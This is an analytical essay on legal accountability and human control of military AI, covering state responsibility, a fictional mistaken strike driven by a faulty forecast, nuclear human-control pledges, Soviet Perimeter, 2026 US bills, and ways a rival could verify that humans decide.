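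Criminal law and state responsibility treat mistakes differently. A soldier who attacks a bus believing it is a tank usually commits no war crime, because Article 32 of the Rome Statute excludes liability when a mistake of fact removes the required intent or knowledge. So a person who believes a machine's persuasive but wrong output can escape criminal liability. But a state can break many of its obligations without anyone intending to. The main dispute is about self-defence, where some governments would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake.

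A state that has broken the law must stop, offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Governments often pay without admitting they did wrong. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, but it did not accept legal liability.

State responsibility therefore answers part of Sparrow's question, since the state owes the victims an explanation and compensation even if no individual knew enough to be guilty. It does less to deter the people who make decisions, because taxpayers pay the compensation and B usually cannot take A to the International Court of Justice unless A has consented to its jurisdiction.

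### When the signal comes before the decision

A criminal conviction usually requires a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. There may be neither when a brain-computer interface uses a reactive trigger, which fires when the operator's brain first recognises a target. White (2008), in *Brave New World*, pointed out that courts have never had to decide why they require an act. The reason may be that nobody could prove what a person was thinking, or that it is unfair to punish thoughts at all. A weapon that records its operator's brain activity might supply that proof, and the two reasons would then lead to different verdicts.

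White relied partly on experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wished and to note when they decided. Activity in their brains began about 350 milliseconds before the reported decision, and the movement followed about 200 milliseconds after it. Libet believed that people could still veto the movement in those 200 milliseconds. A weapon that fires on the earlier brain activity would remove that chance, which is also Koecke's objection to the reactive trigger. Scientists still dispute what Libet's results mean, but White's legal point holds for any gun that fires before its operator has decided to shoot.

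White feared that states would have an incentive to develop weapons that let soldiers commit war crimes no court could punish. He also thought it unfair to concentrate blame on the operator merely for being the last person involved. He therefore proposed extending command responsibility to officers who approve such weapons despite an unreasonable risk of war crimes, and to developers who know how unreliable the weapons are. One precedent for trying suppliers dates from after the Second World War, when a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B and who knew that the SS used it to kill people. But the United States shielded the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun from prosecution because it wanted his expertise.

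Extending command responsibility this far would require changing the law, because a superior's liability depends on a subordinate's crime and the operator may not have committed one. It would be simpler to create an offence of approving a weapon while knowing that it takes the decision away from its user. The prosecutor would then have to prove only what the approving officer knew, without establishing what happened in the operator's brain.

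That offence would not cover a two-way implant that gives its user false certainty. If the implant makes a commander mistake a ferry for a warship and order a strike, the commander acts voluntarily and intends to fire, but does not know that the target is civilian. This is an honest mistake of fact, and blame shifts towards whoever designed the implant or approved its use. Lawyers have not settled such cases. *Neurotechnology & the law* (Lloyd and Lambert, 2026) still lists command responsibility and criminal liability among the difficult questions that military neurotechnology raises.

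### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person takes the blame for a failure and the technology is protected. In a car, the crumple zone protects the people inside. Her research on aviation, which Bo quotes, found that automated systems gradually took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. When a supposedly foolproof system failed, people blamed the nearest human operator.

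In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But people are bad at monitoring a car that rarely needs them to intervene, which was her job.

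A's commander is in an even weaker position. The log will record that the commander approved the shot, but it may not record that three seconds were too few to check the recommendation. Keeping a human in the loop can therefore protect the government and the software company more than it protects B's pilot. To avoid this, investigators would have to begin by establishing what each person could have changed and how much time they had.

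*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) adds integrators, the people who connect an AI system to its users' screens, procedures and data. Investigations tend to overlook them. After a failure, the usual explanations are "design faults" or "user error", but the problem may lie in how the system was integrated.

Müller and colleagues give the example of the Japanese navy's codes in 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. To check, they had a false report broadcast that the island was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame the repeated use of one codeword, which better training and procedures could have prevented. Failures are even harder to find in decisions on war. A government that strikes first may never learn whether the other side would have attacked, so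 it cannot tell whether its system gave good advice.

Müller and colleagues want compulsory training for integrators, minimum standards for their responsibilities, and codes of conduct with rules of accountability. They also note that integrators may be outside contractors whom politicians can overrule or dismiss. If governments hold these contractors accountable without giving them the power to delay a system they consider unsafe, integrators too will take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

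### A faulty recommendation

In this fictional case, B's navy begins loading missiles at a port opposite one of A's islands. A's forecasting system puts the chance of an attack within a day at 85 percent and recommends striking the port first. In fact, B is preparing for its annual exercise, which it is holding two months early. The system has no record of an exercise at that time of year. A strikes the port, killing 40 sailors and six dockworkers.

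The analyst who received the forecast noticed that the loading resembled last year's exercise, but she left this out of her report because the system had been right for months and her superiors wanted an answer within the hour. She has probably committed no crime, since she did not direct the state and believed that an attack from the port was imminent. But she is the easiest person to blame, because only she saw what was wrong. She should have reported the resemblance, though the superiors who taught her to trust the system and gave her an hour share the fault.

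The vendor had warned, deep in the manual, that forecasts were unreliable when a rival changed its calendar. By Sparrow's reasoning, the buyer became responsible once warned. That would be fair if the warning had been prominent, but the contractor who integrated the system left it off the analyst's screen, and the vendor approved the design. A could perhaps sue the vendor for supplying a bad product, but the dockworkers' families probably could not. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, says that someone wrongly targeted by such a system has "no real legal recourse".

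The commander of A's navy asked whether B might be preparing an exercise. His staff told him the system had rated this unlikely, and he recommended the strike. He might be senior enough to count as directing A's military action, but he too believed an attack was coming. Command responsibility would not apply either, because his subordinates committed no war crime by striking a military port, unless the expected civilian harm was excessive. Morally, he is more at fault than the analyst. He asked the right question but accepted an answer from the system he was questioning, although he had the rank to demand another source.

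The head of government approved the strike after a ten-minute briefing. She had the authority to use force, and an unprovoked attack that killed 46 people might be serious enough to count as aggression. But nobody had told her about the exercise, and that omission, which helped to cause the attack, may also protect her. If she honestly believed the forecast, a court would probably find that she did not know the facts that made the strike unlawful. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the analyst had included her doubt and the head of government had ignored it.

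A itself has the weakest defence. It attacked a state that was not about to attack it. If it pleads a reasonable mistake, the hurried report, the missing warning and the short briefing all count against it. B can claim compensation without proving which person was most at fault. But to show that the mistake was unreasonable, B would need the analyst's notes, the system's logs and a copy of what was on the screen, and A holds all of them.

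## Can promises of human control be checked?

After the strike on the port, B can read whatever A has promised about human control, but A holds the records that would show whether it kept the promise. Real governments face the same problem. Several of their rivals have promised that people will make the most serious decisions about using force, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they do.

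### What the nuclear powers have said

States agree most widely on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States set out its position in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which TechYes quotes. Britain and France made a commitment with it the same year, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, must make decisions on nuclear weapons. The White House published their statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

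| Who | When | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | A human stays "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use |
| United States, Britain, France | 2022 | "human control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States, China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

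None of these statements covers Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The United States tried to widen the group in February 2023 with a political declaration on military AI. A State Department official told reporters that every country signing the first version would agree to involve humans in any use of nuclear weapons (Defense One, 2023). The version that 51 countries had signed by the end of that year omitted this commitment.

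China hesitated before it agreed. Four months before the Lima meeting, The Diplomat explained that the offer had little appeal in Beijing because the Americans had already made the commitment publicly and seemed to be coaxing China into a promise that required nothing new of the United States. Xi accepted it anyway, perhaps because it also required little of China.

The 2024 sentence that China accepted is narrower than the older American, British and French texts. It covers only the decision itself, while they also cover the actions that inform a decision, such as judging whether a warning is real.

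### How machines can surround a human decision

A decision to launch comes late in a chain of events. Satellites and radars detect something, and software estimates whether it is a missile and where it is heading. Officers confer and alert the president. Planners have already prepared options, each with its own targets. The president either refuses or picks one, which crews then carry out.

AI could do much of the detecting, estimating and planning while the president still makes the choice. Suppose software reports a 95 percent chance of attack and recommends one option with six minutes left. If the president accepts, a human has controlled the decision in the sense of the 2024 statement. The American wording requires more, since someone like Stanislav Petrov would have to take part in assessing the warning. But a person can be in the loop and still just relay whatever the software reports.

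Pledges to keep nuclear weapons under human control also leave out other weapons that might start the war. A 2022 CNAS commentary pointed out that American and Chinese nuclear command still required a human decision, but the automatic defences on ships that might meet in a confrontation did not. Its author had spoken with retired Chinese military leaders and found that neither side trusted the other on the subject.

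### Perimeter and the automated threat

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union went beyond automated warning and built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion with radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

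A person still made the last decision, so Perimeter could arguably satisfy the 2024 statement. But that person would have been a junior officer whose knowledge of the outside world came mainly from the machine. One argument for Perimeter was that it improved safety, because leaders who are confident of retaliation after their deaths have less reason to launch on a warning that may be false.

In 2019 two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a system similar to Perimeter. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond, and called for an AI system with responses decided in advance. Their system would go beyond Perimeter if no officer had to confirm the launch.

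Schwartz and Horowitz looked at a different motive, intimidation. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to two climbers tied together on a cliff. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. The prospect of suicide won't stop a computer from launching unless someone programs it to take that into account, so a leader who hands it the launch decision is like a climber who has moved very close to the edge.

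Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three experiments, one on British members of parliament and two on representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO countries not to give certain kinds of military help. The researchers randomly varied the warning. Some participants read an ambiguous threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Others read an explicit nuclear threat, which Russia would carry out either through an automated launch system or by ordinary means. Participants then judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO gave that help anyway, and whether to give in.

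Explicit threats were more believable than ambiguous ones and made people more willing to give in. Automation strengthened threats in some way in all three experiments, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent" because it did not always improve both credibility and effectiveness. Automation also had drawbacks for the side making the threat. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. Members of the public also thought an automated threat was more likely than an ordinary one to end in accidental nuclear use, while the members of parliament saw no significant difference.

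These results come from a survey of people who risked nothing by defying Russia. The experimenters also told participants which kind of system Russia had, whereas a real British government would have to decide whether to believe Russia's claims about it. A state that threatens with automation has to prove that no human can stop the launch, which is about as hard as proving that a human can. The Soviet Union never tried to prove this because it kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter other states.

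Schwartz and Horowitz warn that nuclear-armed states may have a reason to adopt automated launch, though neither recommends it. A promise of human control therefore has to hold even when a state would gain an advantage by breaking it or pretending to break it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The broadest and least precise promise so far took shape over two meetings in the autumn of 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi called for AI development to stay "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a US-China AI Dialogue and said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" between the two countries.

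The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent described the result to CNBC in three ways, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single shot by one aircraft, but the other two might not.

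China's account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". In that account, Xi did not mention military operations. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, however, American diplomats who were resisting a binding treaty in Geneva said that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

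VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The 2024 sentence covers far less, but both governments put it in writing. If American and Chinese officials disagreed next year about what the presidents had promised in Shenzhen, they would have to rely on Bessent's interview and Xinhua's summary.

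### "Major" and "involved" over the disputed sea

Suppose that A and B had made the same promise before the radar lock. "Major" could refer to an operation's size or its consequences. One missile fired at one aircraft is a small operation, so the promise would not apply to A's shot if "major" meant size. It might apply if "major" meant consequences and B answered by bombing A's airfields, but A's commander would have to classify the shot before knowing what B would do. A could also say that the only operation it "launched" was the patrol, which a person ordered that morning.

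The word "involved" is even harder. The table shows how four meanings of it apply to three cases: A's aircraft firing on its own, the commander approving a shot in three seconds, and the mistaken strike on B's port, which A's head of government approved after a ten-minute briefing.

| A human is "involved" if someone... | Aircraft fires on its own | Commander approves in three seconds | Head of government approves port strike |
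|---|---|---|---|
| approved the orders in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| could still stop the attack | Only if the missile accepts an abort order | Yes | Yes |
| ordered this particular attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| checked the software against other evidence | No | No | No |

A and B could honestly disagree about whether A kept its promise in every case or broke it in every case, if A used the first meaning and B used the last.

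Governments could settle some of this by defining their terms together, though even specialists find that hard work. American and Chinese experts who have met unofficially since 2019 had to write parallel glossaries to be sure what the other side meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines. He also wants governments to work through scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Two delegations that filled in a table like the one above would at least learn where they disagreed.

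### Laws that would bind the Pentagon

A country can also write its promise into law, as the United States has partly done for nuclear weapons. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act sets no penalty for violating this principle, which concerns carrying out a decision more than reaching one. A bipartisan bill from 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

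Members of Congress introduced several more bills in 2026. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three of them. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two others in June, one of them with the Republican Tom Cotton, and his office describes both in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. The Senate's annual defence bill includes some material from these bills.

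| Bill | Nuclear weapons | Other uses of AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | AI may not launch them | A human must authorise lethal autonomous attacks | Introduced in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | AI may not target or launch them | No offensive fully autonomous weapons | Introduced in June |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Humans stay in decisions on their use | A named commander keeps ultimate authority; records for later review | Introduced in June |
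| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | No separate rule in Kelly's summary | People can understand, supervise, intervene in or end a use of force | Large parts in the Senate defence bill |
| WARP Act (Kelly and Cotton) | None | Study of how AI affects soldiers' skills | Senate defence bill has a section on the subject |
| Senate defence bill, S. 4784 | AI may not decide to launch or detonate them | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force | Not passed |

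The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which is separate from the decision to launch. Under the Senate text, software could therefore choose what each missile should hit and leave the president to approve the list.

Kelly's first bill matters most for decision-support systems because it would require meaningful human judgement for "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as for weapons. The Geneva text has no such rule. The bill would also create a database of failures, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that included breakdowns between people and machines and attacks that did not match what a commander intended. The WARP Act addresses whether soldiers can still judge a situation when the software is missing or corrupted, which matters because their approval provides very little human control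 if they can't.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would in effect override Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The provision would stop the Pentagon from dropping the current standard on its own, though that standard does not require a person to approve every shot. All of these bills restrict the Defense Department, so a president who asked a chatbot whether to go to war would break none of them.

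The committee sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. The bill has been stuck since. On 14 July a vote to begin debate failed, 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to the spending and to Trump's actions against Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate withdrew the motion to begin debate on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The day before, the House had voted 219 to 206 to pass its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents.

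In November, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a law firm analysis published by Legal 500, called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Negotiators still had not agreed on a text in early December. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

Even a strong law requiring human control would reassure Americans more than it would reassure China, because Congress can demand records and question officials under oath, while Beijing can only read the statute. Still, a rival has somewhat better reason to believe a law than a policy, because a president can change a policy quickly but would need Congress to change a law.

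### Why a rival can't see who decides

Older arms control dealt mostly with things that inspectors could count, so a country that wanted to cheat had to build, move and hide physical objects. Satellites can photograph missile silos. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried.

Human control leaves no physical trace, since it can depend on a single software setting that someone could change by data link while an aircraft is in the air. An inspector who read the software one day could not be sure it was the same the next. States will also refuse to show their code to a rival, who could search it for ways to deceive the aircraft.

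Even perfect access to the software would not let inspectors check the commander's judgment. They might confirm that A's aircraft cannot fire without an order, while A's commander approves every recommendation within two seconds and no machine records whether he understood what he was approving.

### Evidence that A could offer B

*Logs* come closest to showing what happened. A log of the times of the lock, the software's recommendation, the commander's order and the shot would show whether a person acted first and how long they took. A long series of logs would show more than a single log. If commanders had approved 300 recommendations in a row, at two seconds each, B could reasonably conclude that the approvals were a formality.

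A could alter a log before handing it over. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy based on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone edits the file, the code computed from it changes. A would deposit the code after each patrol and keep the log secret. If a dispute arose over an incident, A would release the log and B could check that it matched the deposited code. This would expose later tampering, but not entries that were false when the aircraft recorded them.

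*Inspections* would work better if A used hardware to enforce its promise. Many American nuclear weapons have locks that open only with a code. A could fit a similar lock to the missile launcher on its fighters and require a fresh code from the ground for every shot. Inspectors could test the lock and seal it without reading any of the aircraft's software. In wartime, jamming could leave A's aircraft unable to shoot, so A would probably insist on a right to remove the locks. B could then at least tell from broken seals that something had changed, provided that inspectors were still allowed to look.

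*Exercises* show behaviour instead of equipment. B's observers could watch A's aircraft turn away when one of B's fighters locks its radar on it. But A would choose its most cautious settings for the day. Exercises can still reveal how A trains its people, for instance whether its commanders ever refuse the software's advice.

Real patrols provide a better sample, because A does not know which encounter B will treat as a test, but collecting enough encounters can take years. Suppose B wants to be 95 percent sure that A's aircraft wrongly fire in fewer than one encounter in 400. If the true rate were one in 400, the chance of seeing no wrongful shot in *n* encounters would be (399/400)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5 percent at about 1,200 encounters. At 200 encounters a year, B would need six years without a wrongful shot. A software update would restart the count, and peacetime encounters would not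 show how the aircraft behave in a crisis, when A may have changed the settings.

*Incident channels* show what a government is prepared to admit. If A's aircraft fired without an order, A could tell B so within the hour. B would have to consider whether A was blaming a machine for a deliberate attack, and a log with a deposited code would help A support its account. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the value of an American-Chinese hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. Officers who already know each other are more likely to believe a surprising explanation, and Xi asked in September for regular contact between the two countries' armed forces to prevent crises, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*.

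*Unilateral declarations* are the easiest of these measures to make and provide the least information by themselves. They are more useful when an outsider can tell that a state has broken them. Almost nothing B might observe would contradict "Our forces remain under human control," whereas a single missile would disprove "Our uncrewed aircraft will not fire first at crewed aircraft in peacetime." B would not need to know who or what inside A had made the decision. Such a specific declaration would take away some of A's freedom of action, which is also why B might take it seriously.

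That approach fails for nuclear launch because nobody can wait for the one observation that would disprove the promise. Outsiders have to depend on intelligence and on insiders who disclose what they know. The West learned the details of Perimeter only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, from people who had worked on Soviet nuclear forces. Schiff's bill would protect Defense Department staff who report misuse of AI through confidential channels inside the United States. Those reports would not go to China or Russia, but an official who planned to break the promise secretly would have to worry about more colleagues reporting it.
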